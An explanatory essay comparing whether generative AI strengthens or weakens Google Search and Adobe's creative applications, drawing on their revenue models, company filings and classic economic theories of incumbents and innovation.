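# Does generative AI strengthen or weaken established products? Google Search and Adobe's creative suite compared

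## How Google Search and Adobe's creative suite earn their money

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, video or sound on request. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Generative AI can both strengthen and weaken an incumbent product, meaning one that already leads its market when a new technology arrives. The owner can add it to the product and give users more reason to stay, but the same technology lets those users do the job elsewhere, sometimes for free. Google Search and Adobe's creative applications, the best known of which is the photo editor Photoshop, are useful cases for testing which effect is larger.

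Google Search and Adobe's creative suite both led their markets before ChatGPT. Google handled the great majority of the world's web searches. The head of Adobe's digital media business told investors in December 2022 that Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere Pro and other core products continued to lead their categories. This was Adobe's own assessment, but it was hardly controversial. Both companies moved quickly on generative AI. Adobe (2023) announced Firefly, its own family of image-making models, on 21 March 2023 and added it to Photoshop on 23 May as Generative Fill, a tool that extends a picture or adds and removes objects in it. Google announced its plans the same month in *Supercharging Search with generative AI*.

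Google's Gemini family includes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Adobe largely lacks one, so it trains specialised models for pictures, video and sound, and buys access to others, including Google's. Search should be holding up better than Photoshop if owning the model is what protects an established product, but Adobe may have the stronger position if users' files, habits and contracts matter more. Comparing the two products can't test this cleanly, because they also make money in very different ways, and a loss of users would show up in their financial results at different speeds.

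### What durability means

Durability is how long a product can keep its users, prices and profit against rivals and substitutes. Nobody can measure it directly because it concerns the future, but four signs give indirect evidence.

The most obvious measure of a product's strength is usage: how many people use it, how often, and for which tasks. Price is another, since a product that must discount to keep its customers is weaker than it looks from its user numbers. Profit should be counted after subtracting what the company now spends on AI models, free versions or distribution deals just to keep its position. The last measure is switching cost, which is the money and time users would lose by leaving and the work they would have to redo. High switching costs can keep customers for years after they have stopped liking a product.

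Revenue is not on the list, because it can grow while durability falls. Take an invented subscription product that raises its price and adds AI features in the same year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100 | 85 |
| Price per year | $10 | $13 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,105 |
| Ordinary running costs | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of the new AI features | $0 | $200 |
| Profit | $600 | $505 |

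The business has lost 15% of its customers and its profit is down by 16%, but a headline would call it a good year because revenue is up by 10.5%. The owner can probably repeat the price rise once or twice, because the remaining customers have the most to lose by leaving. If a rival then writes a program that opens their old files, they can leave too. Slower revenue growth can also be misleading, because a company that gives away a free version may report it while gaining users who will pay for a decade.

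### From a query to a payment

Google Search costs its users nothing. Advertisers pay for it, mostly one click at a time.

A Google search begins with a query, the words that a person types or speaks. Google's computers find the matching web pages and, separately, hold an auction among advertisers who want to reach someone asking that question. Google tells advertisers that it holds an auction at every search, with different auctions for different places on the page. Each advertiser sets in advance the most it will pay for one click. The highest bid doesn't automatically win, because Google gives each advertiser an Ad Rank based on the bid, the quality of the ad and the page behind it, and the context, such as the searcher's location, device and exact words. An ad that falls below a minimum rank does not appear, even if the space stays empty.

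Google normally earns money from a search only if the searcher clicks an ad, and the advertiser then pays only what it needed to beat the next competitor. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad in this example needs a rank of 40 to appear above the results and 8 to appear below them. The advertisers at 80 and 50 appear above the results. The first pays just enough to beat 50, and the second, with no qualified competitor beneath it, pays just enough to clear 40. Below the results, the advertiser at 30 pays just enough to beat 10, and the advertiser at 10 pays just enough to clear 8. The advertiser at 5 falls short of 8, so its ad doesn't appear.

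If Ad Rank were simply the bid multiplied by a quality score (the real calculation includes more factors), an advertiser with a quality score of 10 that bid $8 would have a rank of 80. It would pay $5.01 per click, just enough to beat a runner-up with a rank of 50. If the runner-up spent its budget elsewhere, the top advertiser would pay only about $4 to clear the minimum. The price of a click therefore depends on how many advertisers want the same searcher, so Google could lose pricing power without losing users if advertisers found another good place to spend.

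Put together, the steps give an identity, a statement that is true by definition:

revenue = queries × paid clicks per query × price per click

Multiplying the last two terms gives revenue per query, the average amount Google earns each time someone searches. Revenue varies widely between queries, because a search for car insurance attracts many advertisers while a question about the date of a battle attracts none. Google could lose a large share of its history questions to a chatbot with little effect on revenue, but a small loss of insurance searches would reduce it noticeably.

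Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report of Google's parent company to American regulators, shows that paid clicks rose by 6% and the average price per click by 7%. Together these imply revenue growth of 13.4% (1.06 × 1.07 = 1.134), which matches the reported growth of "Google Search & other". That revenue line also includes advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, and Alphabet does not publish revenue for Search alone.

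Google also does not publish the number of queries, beyond "trillions" a year, which is a more serious gap for judging durability. Paid clicks are queries multiplied by paid clicks per query, so the 6% rise could have many explanations. Queries might have risen by 10% while paid clicks per query fell by 3.6%, or people might have searched less and clicked on ads more often per search. The published figures fit both explanations, which imply very different futures for the product.

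Alphabet also pays browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers for access to users who search on Google. It reports these payments under traffic acquisition costs, which came to $59.9 billion in 2025 and also include payments to outside websites and apps that show Google's ads. The payments for access to searchers are a cost of defending Google's search business, and they long predate generative AI.

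Google Search & other brought in about $162 billion in 2022, the last year before Google added generative AI to the product. Its revenue has grown every year since, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 17% growth for that quarter.

### How Adobe's subscriptions work

Adobe sells creative software, and its customers pay whether or not they use it. Its flagship is Creative Cloud, a subscription to a set of applications. The bundle was already large before generative AI. In its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2022, Adobe counted more than twenty products available through a single subscription. Photoshop edits images, and Lightroom organises and corrects photographs. Illustrator draws vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size, so designers use it for logos and packaging. Premiere Pro edits video, and After Effects adds titles and visual effects. Customers can also subscribe to many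 of these applications individually. Adobe Express is a simpler application for quick designs such as social media posts. Acrobat, which is for PDF documents, is a big business of its own and only loosely part of the creative suite.

Firefly is the name of both a family of AI models that Adobe trains and a separate Adobe application. The models run inside Photoshop, Illustrator and Adobe's other creative programs. The application has its own subscription plans and lets users generate pictures, video and sound with Adobe's models or with partner models, which are other companies' models offered inside Adobe's software. Adobe meters AI generation in generative credits. Creative Cloud and Firefly plans include a monthly allowance, free plans include a small one, and heavy users can buy more.

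Three kinds of customer use all this, and they differ in how easily they could leave:

- Professionals are the designers, photographers, illustrators and video editors who use the main applications for a living. They have years of practice and archives of files in Adobe's formats.
- Occasional creators include students, small shopkeepers and people who post online. They want a decent result quickly, often use Express or a free plan, and have little invested in any particular tool.
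- Companies buy for whole teams. They care about shared files, brand rules and legal risk, and they sign contracts that often run for more than a year.

Adobe does not report revenue for its creative applications alone. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 puts Acrobat and Express in a group called Business Professionals & Consumers. Another group, Creative & Marketing Professionals, combines Photoshop and related applications with software that large firms use to run websites and marketing campaigns. Subtracting that software's revenue from the second group's subscription revenue leaves about $10.9 billion for fiscal 2025, the nearest available estimate for the creative applications. The estimate is rough because Adobe may book parts of a bundle in either group.

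The identity for a subscription business is shorter than the one for advertising:

recurring revenue = subscribers × average price

Companies usually report it as annual recurring revenue, or ARR, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. ARR differs from revenue, which accumulates over a period. Someone who takes out a $60-a-month plan at the start of November adds $720 to ARR at once, but only about $60 to Adobe's revenue for the fiscal year that closes at the end of that month. From one year to the next, ARR changes like this:

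ARR at the end = ARR at the start + new sales − cancellations + price rises

Adobe has long encouraged customers to move to more expensive plans, which has the same effect as a price rise. In its fiscal 2022 report, Adobe described a pricing strategy meant to "migrate our customers to higher-value offerings".

Adobe, like Google with its queries, does not publish the figures that would be most useful for judging durability. Total ARR grew by 11.5% in fiscal 2025, to $25.2 billion, but Adobe does not divide the increase into new sales, cancellations and price rises. The growth could have come from strong demand with few cancellations, or from higher prices that outweighed a steady loss of customers. The total also changes with exchange rates, because Adobe recalculates ARR at new rates each December. The 2025 recalculation added about $460 million (Adobe, 2025).

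When someone takes a question to a chatbot instead of Google, Google immediately loses a possible ad click. But a designer who stops using Photoshop keeps paying Adobe until the subscription ends, and a company keeps paying until its contract ends. Trouble at Adobe would therefore probably appear in how often people use the applications before it appeared in revenue. However, people on free plans also count as users, and they add nothing to ARR. Adobe (2026) told investors in March that more than 80 million people a month were using the free versions of its creative applications, 50% more than a year earlier.

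Before generative AI, Adobe's creative business was about a fourteenth the size of Google's search advertising. In December 2022 Adobe reported creative ARR of $11.6 billion, and its total revenue for that fiscal year was $17.6 billion. Comparing the $11.6 billion with the $10.9 billion estimate for fiscal 2025 would show a decline that didn't happen, because Adobe has since redrawn its customer groups and now places Express with Acrobat. By the same subtraction used for the 2025 estimate, the creative applications brought in about $9.1 billion in fiscal 2023.

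### Frontier models, and how a company gets one

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust during training until the model can predict patterns in huge quantities of text, images and other data. A frontier model stands out for its breadth as well as its skill. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program and answer questions about a photograph. The best model this year will be ordinary by next year, so a company that wants to own a frontier model has to keep paying for new ones.

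A company can train such a model itself, but this takes specialist researchers, enormous amounts of data and computing equipment on a scale that few firms can afford. Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on technical infrastructure, was $91.4 billion in 2025. Alphabet reports its shared AI research outside the division that contains Search, in a part of the accounts that lost $16.8 billion that year. Calculating Search's profit after the cost of defending it therefore means subtracting some share of Gemini's development costs, but Alphabet does not say what that share should be.

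Renting a model is far cheaper to start with. The customer's software sends each request to the owner's computers, and the customer pays according to the amount of text or the number of images processed. Alphabet rents out its own models this way, and reported in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers were processing more than 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute through them. The remaining option is to download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on one's own or hired machines. This avoids the supplier's fee and dependence on the supplier, but the user still has to pay for computing, and the best downloadable models usually trail the best closed ones.

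Google trains its own AI model, Gemini. At the start of 2026, Gemini 3 powered both AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a conversational search in which Gemini writes the whole answer. Gemini is also the name of a separate chat application, which had 950 million monthly users by July 2026. Google controls the model, the chips and the product, so it can work to lower the cost of an answer at every stage. Alphabet cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% per unit during 2025.

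Adobe trains its own generative models, called Firefly, and rents others from partners. The Firefly models make and edit media, so they fall outside the definition of a frontier model regardless of their quality. Adobe sells them partly on legal safety. It trains them on licensed and public-domain material, and on certain business plans it covers customers against copyright claims over most of what they generate. Adobe relies on partners for much of its other generative AI. By March 2026 the Firefly application offered more than 30 models, including some from Google and OpenAI, and Adobe had also added partner models to Photoshop and Illustrator. Renting spares Adobe the expense of developing frontier models but doesn't give it exclusive access to them, so a designer who uses a Google model in Photoshop can also use it directly through Google.

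## Why a frontier model might strengthen or weaken an established product

A designer can use the same Google model inside Photoshop or directly through Google, so the model alone can't keep that designer at Adobe. Two opposing arguments follow from this. The reinforcement argument is that building frontier models into an established product makes it harder to displace, because the leader already has users, data and sales channels that a newcomer lacks. The commoditisation argument is that frontier models make what the product does cheap and available from many sellers, so those advantages lose most of their value. Much of the reasoning on both sides is decades older than ChatGPT and was written about body scanners, steel and photocopiers.

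People use the word "commodity" for both AI models and the applications built on them, but the effects on application makers differ. If many companies sell similar models at falling prices, application makers gain because they pay less for the models they use. If the application itself becomes a commodity, its maker loses. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, notes that OpenAI's prices for access to its models have fallen by 97% since it launched GPT-3, and concludes that value is moving from models to applications. This is a claim about commoditised models, and Adobe stands to benefit if Dubach is right.

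### Who profits when anyone can copy the invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 article, Teece asked why inventors so often lose to the companies that follow them. One of his main examples is the CAT scanner, which takes cross-sectional X-rays of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead, and within eight it had left the business, even though its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric could, and hospitals already trusted it as a supplier. It developed a competing scanner and eventually took over the market.

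Teece calls what General Electric had "complementary assets", meaning whatever a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it. He argues that patents often fail to stop rivals from copying an invention, because rivals can design around many patents at modest cost. Once several firms have the technology, having it earns little, and the profit goes to whoever controls the scarce assets that all of them need. A firm with a complete monopoly over such an asset could take all the profit from someone else's invention.

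Several companies sell frontier models, and a developer that pulls ahead can probably expect others to follow. The profit should then go to firms with an audience, advertisers or an archive of customers' files, such as Google and Adobe.

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) applies Teece's reasoning to AI in large companies. Costa argues that the leading models now differ by fractions of a point on most public tests, so the choice of model rarely decides whether a project succeeds. The hard part is connecting the model to company data, respecting each employee's access rights, satisfying security rules and redesigning the work. Costa cites research from MIT's Project NANDA that found about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit.

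Costa works for HCLTech, which sells technology services, and labels his chart of converging test scores as illustrative. The 95% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since pilots could fail because the models were not yet good enough as well as because integration is hard. But his argument usefully distinguishes between customers. He concedes that model quality may matter more for very small organisations, which have simple data and few rules to follow. Adobe's occasional creators are in roughly that position, while its corporate customers face most of the obstacles on his list. Generative AI should therefore strengthen Adobe's position more among corporate customers than among students and shopkeepers.

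Teece also limited his argument to assets specialised to the new technology, because generic assets, which anyone can buy or rent, give a leader no advantage. A new software company can rent computing, take card payments and reach users through an app store without help from Google or Adobe. Whether an AI product needs specialised assets depends on the task. An advertising agency that will revise a picture twenty times benefits from having it as a layered Photoshop file, while someone who wants a picture for a birthday invitation doesn't.

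Timing also limits the argument. An industry usually goes through a period of competing designs before buyers settle on one, the dominant design. During that period, Teece wrote, complementary assets "do not loom large", because firms are still competing over what the product should be. AI search arguably hasn't settled yet. It could end up as a page of links with a summary on top, a conversation, or an agent that completes the task. If it becomes an agent, an excellent results page may be worth much less than it is today.

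A technology can also damage the complementary assets themselves, which is a more serious problem. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) call this a complementary-asset discontinuity and distinguish it from a change in a firm's core technical knowledge. The winners Teece describes had assets that kept their value when the product changed, such as General Electric's service network. A designer's long practice with Photoshop is an asset to Adobe because it makes switching to other software harder, but a model that follows plain instructions could make that practice less valuable.

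Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, tested the distinction between generic and specialised assets. They followed established firms in four American industries, each over 26 years, as a new technology made the firms' technical skills largely obsolete. In two industries, newcomers could sell the new technology through generic channels. Personal computer makers used ordinary retailers, and small steel mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces used existing resellers. The mills grew from nothing to half of American steel sales in thirty years. The established firms' returns fell in both industries.

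Returns rose in pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, where newcomers needed what the established firms owned. Biotechnology companies needed help with clinical trials and access to large sales forces. Mobile phone companies needed the existing networks to route their calls. Newcomers and established firms therefore cooperated much more in these industries than in computers and steel. Drug companies entered an average of 78 alliances a year and telecommunications companies 53, compared with five for computer companies and six for steel companies.

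This is the best evidence for the reinforcement argument, though it covers only four industries and one of the two telecommunications results was statistically weak. Rothaermel and Hill also judged in hindsight which assets were specialised, and they acknowledge that nobody can make that judgement before a technology exists. Adobe's deals with model developers resemble the drug industry's alliances, but a small biotechnology company could not easily reach doctors by itself, whereas OpenAI and Google can sell image generation directly to anyone with a browser.

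### Skills that carry over

In 1986, after studying major technical changes in airlines, cement and minicomputers, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson gave another reason to expect the leader to do well. They called some changes competence-enhancing because, as Rothaermel and Hill quote them, they "build on existing know-how within a product class". Competence-destroying changes, which newcomers generally start, require new skills in both developing and making the product. If generative AI is competence-enhancing for Google or Adobe, the company should be able to adopt it quickly and come out stronger.

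Google's position looks good on this test because Search already depended on software that interprets language and ranks documents, and the company trains its own frontier models. Adobe is harder to classify. It knows a great deal about images, but training a model to generate them takes different skills from writing software to edit them.

However, Tushman and Anderson's test covers only the skills of firms, and a change can preserve those while destroying the skills of their customers. Adobe's engineers might adapt well to generative AI while a retoucher's ten years of practice lose much of their value, and Adobe's durability depends partly on that practice. A firm can also fail the test and prosper, like the drug companies in Rothaermel and Hill's study, which earned higher returns. Whether customers still need the leader's other assets therefore seems a better guide than whether its technical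 skills carry over.

### What a leader would pay to stay alone

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a market leader will outbid a newcomer for a new technology because the leader has more at stake. Suppose the leader earns a profit of 100 while it has the market to itself. If a newcomer gets the technology and enters, competition pushes prices down and each earns 30. The newcomer would pay up to 30 for the technology, but the leader would pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out, because its profit would otherwise fall from 100 to 30.

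If M is the monopoly profit and D is what each firm earns when there are two, the leader will pay up to M − D and the newcomer up to D. The leader wins whenever M is more than twice D, which is normally true because two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist would. The leader doesn't have to be good at research to win, since in the example it could spend 40 more than the newcomer's limit and be no worse off than if it had let the newcomer in.

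Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on an unstated assumption that the winner of a patent race cannot sell the patent afterwards. If it can, the firm that is better at research wins the race. The two firms then have reason to strike a deal, because one owner would earn 100 while two competitors would together earn 60, so a deal gives them an extra 40 to share. The market still ends up as a monopoly, but the newcomer is as likely as the old leader to own it.

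Both versions assume that there is one technology to buy. Frontier models come from several suppliers, and a newcomer needs only one of them. To keep it out, the leader would have to buy exclusive rights from every supplier. Each supplier can hold out for 30, because if the leader has already bought all the others, the newcomer would pay up to 30 for the last one. With the same profits as before:

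| Suppliers of a good enough model | Cost of buying all of them out | Most the leader would pay | Does exclusion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | Yes, narrowly |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | No |

A market leader could keep capable models from its competitors only if no new supplier appeared and nobody had published a capable model's weights, because a publisher can't take weights back from people who have already downloaded them. Some suppliers are also new competitors, as OpenAI is in search. In practice, Google could not keep good models from other search engines. Microsoft's Bing was using OpenAI's GPT-4 before Google added generative AI to Search.

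Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning still applies to anything that remains scarce. A phone's browser normally has one default search engine, so the company that earns the most from searches can bid the most for that position. For AI, their argument mainly implies that market leaders will pay heavily for access to users. Those payments would protect Google's market share, but part of its profit would go to whoever sells the access.

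### Owning the model or renting it

Google owns its main model and Adobe rents many of the models it offers, which might matter even if neither can keep rivals away from the technology. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice using a mathematical model of one application maker and two AI developers. The application maker starts with one developer's AI model, and the other's arrives later. As it works with an AI model, the application maker learns where the model fails and how best to instruct it. That experience makes it cheaper to adapt the same family of models again, but some of it is useless with a competitor's models.

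Suppose it costs 10 to adapt an AI model the first time, and a competitor's model released a year later would cost 8 to adapt. If a year's experience has cut the cost of adapting the original model to 5, the application maker should stay with it. If experience has cut the cost only to 9, switching is cheaper, but a company committed to its own model can't take the saving.

Xu and colleagues find that common ownership of the AI model and the application raises the two companies' joint profit when this kind of learning is strong enough. The application maker doesn't have to pay a licence fee, so it invests more in adapting the model and gains more experience. Consumers also benefit. When learning is weak, common ownership can leave the companies and consumers worse off, because it shuts out a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt.

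Google runs one family of models in an enormous product and can learn a lot from doing so. Adobe gives up some of that learning in return for the freedom to add whichever image or video model is best at the time. Which approach is better depends on how much experience carries over between models, which mathematics alone can't determine. If most of it does, owning a model protects a product less than Google's defenders tend to assume.

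### Why a leader might hold back

Having more to lose can also make a leader slow. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Call the monopolist's profit P before the invention and P′ after it. The monopolist gains only P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old. For a big enough invention, the outside inventor can collect all of P′. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect.

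Suppose a leader earns 100 from its current product, and a replacement would earn 120. Launching the replacement would gain the leader 20, but it would gain an entrant 120. If the replacement costs 50 to develop, only the entrant will develop it.

Arrow showed that small improvements follow the same pattern. Suppose buyers take 20 − p units at a price of p, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 10 to 8. A monopolist's sales would rise from 5 units to 6 and its profit from 25 to 36, a gain of 11. In a competitive industry, the price would be 10 and sales would be 10 units, so the inventor could charge a royalty of 2 on each unit and collect 20. The monopolist gains less because it limits sales to keep the price high, so it saves on fewer units.

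Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, but with AI, entrants can too. A leader that expects an entrant to launch the new product anyway can't keep its 100 by waiting. If waiting would leave it with 30, and launching first would secure the whole market, then launching is worth 120 − 30 = 90. Arrow treated a monopoly that new innovators could enter as closer to competition. His argument and Gilbert and Newbery's are therefore compatible, because they make different assumptions about what the leader expects to happen if it does nothing.

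This fits what Google and Adobe did, since both announced generative AI for their main products within six months of ChatGPT's release, when doing nothing no longer looked safe. The replacement effect probably still influences what a leader builds, even if it no longer delays the launch. Google has a reason to prefer an AI answer that leaves room for profitable clicks, whereas a rival with no search advertising to protect can just give the answer. In 2025, Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, described Google as racing to build its own AI into Search before someone else's AI disrupts it.

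### Rivals that start with undemanding users

The Harvard professor Clayton Christensen thought that good management could itself cause a market leader to fail, through a process he called disruption. The leader listens to its best customers and keeps improving the product for them, until it offers more than many other customers need. A rival then sells those other customers something simpler and cheaper. The leader lets them go because they were never very profitable. But the rival's product keeps improving until it is good enough for the leader's best customers too.

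Adobe's occasional creators are an obvious place for such a rival to start, because Photoshop's finer controls mostly get in their way. Google's ordinary users already pay nothing, so a rival can't undercut it on price. The closest equivalent starting point is the many questions that attract no advertisers. Someone who gets used to asking a chatbot about medieval battles may later ask it about car insurance, where advertisers do pay to appear.

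Whether a technology disrupts a company also depends on how the company makes money. Danneels notes that Christensen considered the internet disruptive to department stores and full-service brokers but sustaining for catalogue retailers and discount brokers, meaning that it helped their existing business. AI might likewise help Google and hurt Adobe, or the reverse. A market leader that sees the danger can also serve users with basic needs itself, as Adobe does with Express and its free plans, although this costs money and may lead paying customers to downgrade.

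Chatbots also fit Christensen's theory only loosely because they were never simply a cheap, inferior version of search. From the beginning, they were better than a page of links at some tasks, such as rewriting a letter. Christensen (2018) complained that people still widely misunderstood the theory's core concepts, and a common example is calling every strong new competitor "disruptive".

Predictions of this kind about Google have failed before. In his October 2014 article *Peak Google*, Ben Thompson suggested that the company might have passed its peak, much as IBM and Microsoft had when computing moved on from the products they dominated. He expected brand advertising, a larger business than search advertising, to move online and leave Google with a small share. The threat from mobile apps was real, but Google's advertising revenue roughly quadrupled over the following decade. Google had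 responded partly by putting weather forecasts, share prices and other answers directly on the results page, even though it earned nothing from people who read them and left. The replacement effect alone does not easily explain that choice, which is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts that a new technology will displace Google.

### Old parts in a new arrangement

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark set out to explain why apparently minor changes sometimes ruin strong companies. Xerox invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony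 later won the American market with radios that used technology licensed from RCA.

They distinguish a product's components from its architecture, which is how the components fit together. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning is a radical one because both the parts and their arrangement are new. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan but combines them differently. A modular innovation replaces a component without changing the arrangement, as when a digital dial replaces an analogue one in a telephone.

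Architectural changes are hard for leading companies to recognise. Once an industry has settled on a dominant design, its engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. Their knowledge of the arrangement becomes part of the company's routines, such as which teams talk to each other and which information they ignore. Those routines work well until the arrangement changes, then lead people to work on the wrong problems.

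Google and Adobe have each made changes that look modular. AI Overviews add a component to Google's results page, and Generative Fill adds one to Photoshop's workspace. AI Mode is closer to an architectural change, because the model reads the web pages and writes the reply. The ranked list of links no longer sits between the question and the answer, so Google has to find somewhere else for the ads. The equivalent for Adobe would be an assistant that takes a request and returns a finished poster without the user opening a canvas. Henderson and Clark's framework suggests that both companies will find the modular additions easy and the rearrangements awkward, because rearrangements conflict with how they organise their teams and earn their money.

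Neither case fits Henderson and Clark's argument exactly. A frontier model is a new component as well as a reason to rearrange the old ones, so the change is partly radical, and Henderson and Clark regard their categories as matters of degree. Their detailed evidence comes from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, but a software company can try out a new arrangement on some of its users without retooling a factory, and Google has already launched AI Mode. Henderson and Clark's argument therefore seems more useful for predicting where a leader will struggle than for predicting that it will fail.

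### Three routes that are specific to AI

The older theories explain little about how a general-purpose model could take business from a particular product. It could do so in at least three ways, which threaten Google and Adobe to different degrees.

A frontier model might weaken an established product by removing the need for skill. Photoshop takes a long time to learn, so people who know it are reluctant to start again with another product. If a typed request produces the same picture, experienced users have less to lose by leaving, and beginners have less reason to learn Photoshop. Google Search is less exposed because searching never took much skill.

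*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. They expect the price of any work with measurable results to fall towards the cost of the computing that does it, however much training the work used to require. Profits would move to whatever stays scarce, which in their view includes checking the output, trustworthy data, records of where material came from and a willingness to accept liability. Adobe already sells a form of the last of these when it covers business customers against copyright claims.

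Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical and only partly reassuring for Adobe. They note that image generators spread early because people can judge a picture in seconds. Few people will pay for help with a check they can do at a glance. They may still pay for protection against risks they can't see, such as copyright infringement, but that protection matters far more to a company running a national campaign than to a student. Lower skill requirements could also help Adobe, since people who could never use Photoshop may buy an easier version.

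A frontier model might also weaken an established product if people begin their tasks in a chat assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday or make a flyer may never choose a search engine or design program, because the assistant selects it. Google would then lose the query and the possible ad click. Adobe could still provide the tool behind the assistant, but the assistant's owner could use competing suppliers to bargain for better terms.

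Control over contact with customers has mattered before. Teece quotes a participant in the 1980s personal computer industry who complained that manufacturers could not get shelf space and that retailers had the power and the profit. An AI assistant would be in a similar position to those retailers. Google is better protected than Adobe because it owns a popular assistant. If people move from Google Search to Gemini, Google keeps them as users, though it may earn less from each question. Adobe has no general assistant of comparable reach.

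The last route concerns seats, the subscriptions a company buys for each employee who uses a program. If AI makes every designer 25% more productive, eight designers can do the work of ten, and an employer with the same workload needs 20% fewer seats. Adobe could keep its revenue by raising the price of each seat by 25%, or by charging extra for AI generation. It could also lose nothing if cheaper design leads companies to order 25% more of it. Dubach raises the same question about the whole economy, where firms could use AI to cut staff or to produce more with the same staff. This route barely affects Google Search, which sells no seats.

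Adobe is therefore exposed to all three routes, while Google faces mainly the move to assistants. This makes Adobe the more exposed of the two, although Google looks more exposed when one compares customers' contracts. Those contracts can delay Adobe's losses but not prevent them.

### What each argument predicts

Established products are likely to show good early results whether generative AI eventually strengthens or weakens them. Dubach summarises a talk by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, whose position on generative AI was "we know this matters, but we don't know how". In this account, new technology usually passes through three stages. Companies first add it as a feature to products they already sell, then newcomers build products around it and take business from established firms, and finally the market itself changes. Dubach judged that AI was mostly in the first stage. Market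 leaders do well in that stage because they have the most products to add features to, so a year or two of good results is weak evidence of how they will do in the later stages.

Usage and market share can also mislead. Use of a company's product can rise because AI leads people to ask more questions and make more pictures, even while use of rival products rises faster. Google's share of web searches could stay the same while people take more questions to chatbots, because chatbot conversations don't count as web searches. Market share is therefore informative only if it counts every product that does the same job for the user.

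The table shows what each argument predicts over several years. "Revenue per unit" means revenue per query for Google and revenue per subscriber for Adobe.

| Measure | If AI reinforces the product | If AI commoditises the product |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People use it more often and bring new kinds of task to it | Simple tasks leave first, followed by the ones that earn money |
| Revenue per unit | Holds steady or rises, as AI leads to more valuable clicks or dearer plans | Falls, as AI answers replace clicks or users choose cheaper plans |
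| Prices | The company can charge more and still attract new customers | The company discounts, gives away more, or raises prices only for customers who can't easily leave |
| Cost of defence | Jumps at first, then falls as a share of revenue | Keeps rising as a share of revenue, through spending on models, free plans and payments for access to users |
| Rivals' share of the task | Stays small, or rivals sell through the leader's product | Grows, especially among beginners and people with simple needs |

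## AI answers inside Google Search: use and clicks

If generative AI strengthens Google Search, people should search more often and ask new kinds of questions. Google's public statements fit that prediction, although they contain few numbers. Outside researchers have mostly studied how often people open the websites in the results, and they have found a clear decline. The decline matters to Google as well as to the websites, because Gemini writes its answers from their pages.

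### From a question to an AI answer

AI Overviews and AI Mode produce answers in much the same way, but users choose to open AI Mode for a conversation with Gemini, whereas Google decides when to show an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that Google aims to show an overview only when it would add something to the ordinary results and is likely to be reliable. Google withholds overviews on some sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the rules.

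An AI overview appeared for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries run from a location in the United States in March and April 2026. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

Google can split a complicated question into several narrower searches and run them at the same time, which it calls query fan-out. For example, a question about which of two cities suits a family with small children in March might lead to separate searches on weather, playgrounds, flights and hotels. Google's ordinary ranking system finds pages for each search, and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, adds information. Gemini then writes one answer from the results and links to some of the pages. In AI Mode, the user can ask a follow-up question, and Gemini takes the earlier exchange into account.

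Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer questions about events more recent than its training and should reduce the number of invented facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested this by breaking the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and comparing each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, though the researchers' software may have failed to retrieve the relevant text for some of these.

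Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Fan-out probably explains part of this, because a page can rank highly for one of the narrower searches without ranking highly for the original question. A top position in Google's ordinary results therefore doesn't guarantee that Gemini will cite a website.

### Launches and growth in use

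Google began testing AI summaries in Search with volunteers in May 2023. It made them a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, under the name AI Overviews, and extended them to Japan that August. They reached European Union countries in early 2025, by which time Google offered them in more than 100 countries. Google launched AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025 and opened it to all American users in May. Google dates AI Mode's global expansion to October 2025, and by July 2026 it had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what it describes as a single search experience.

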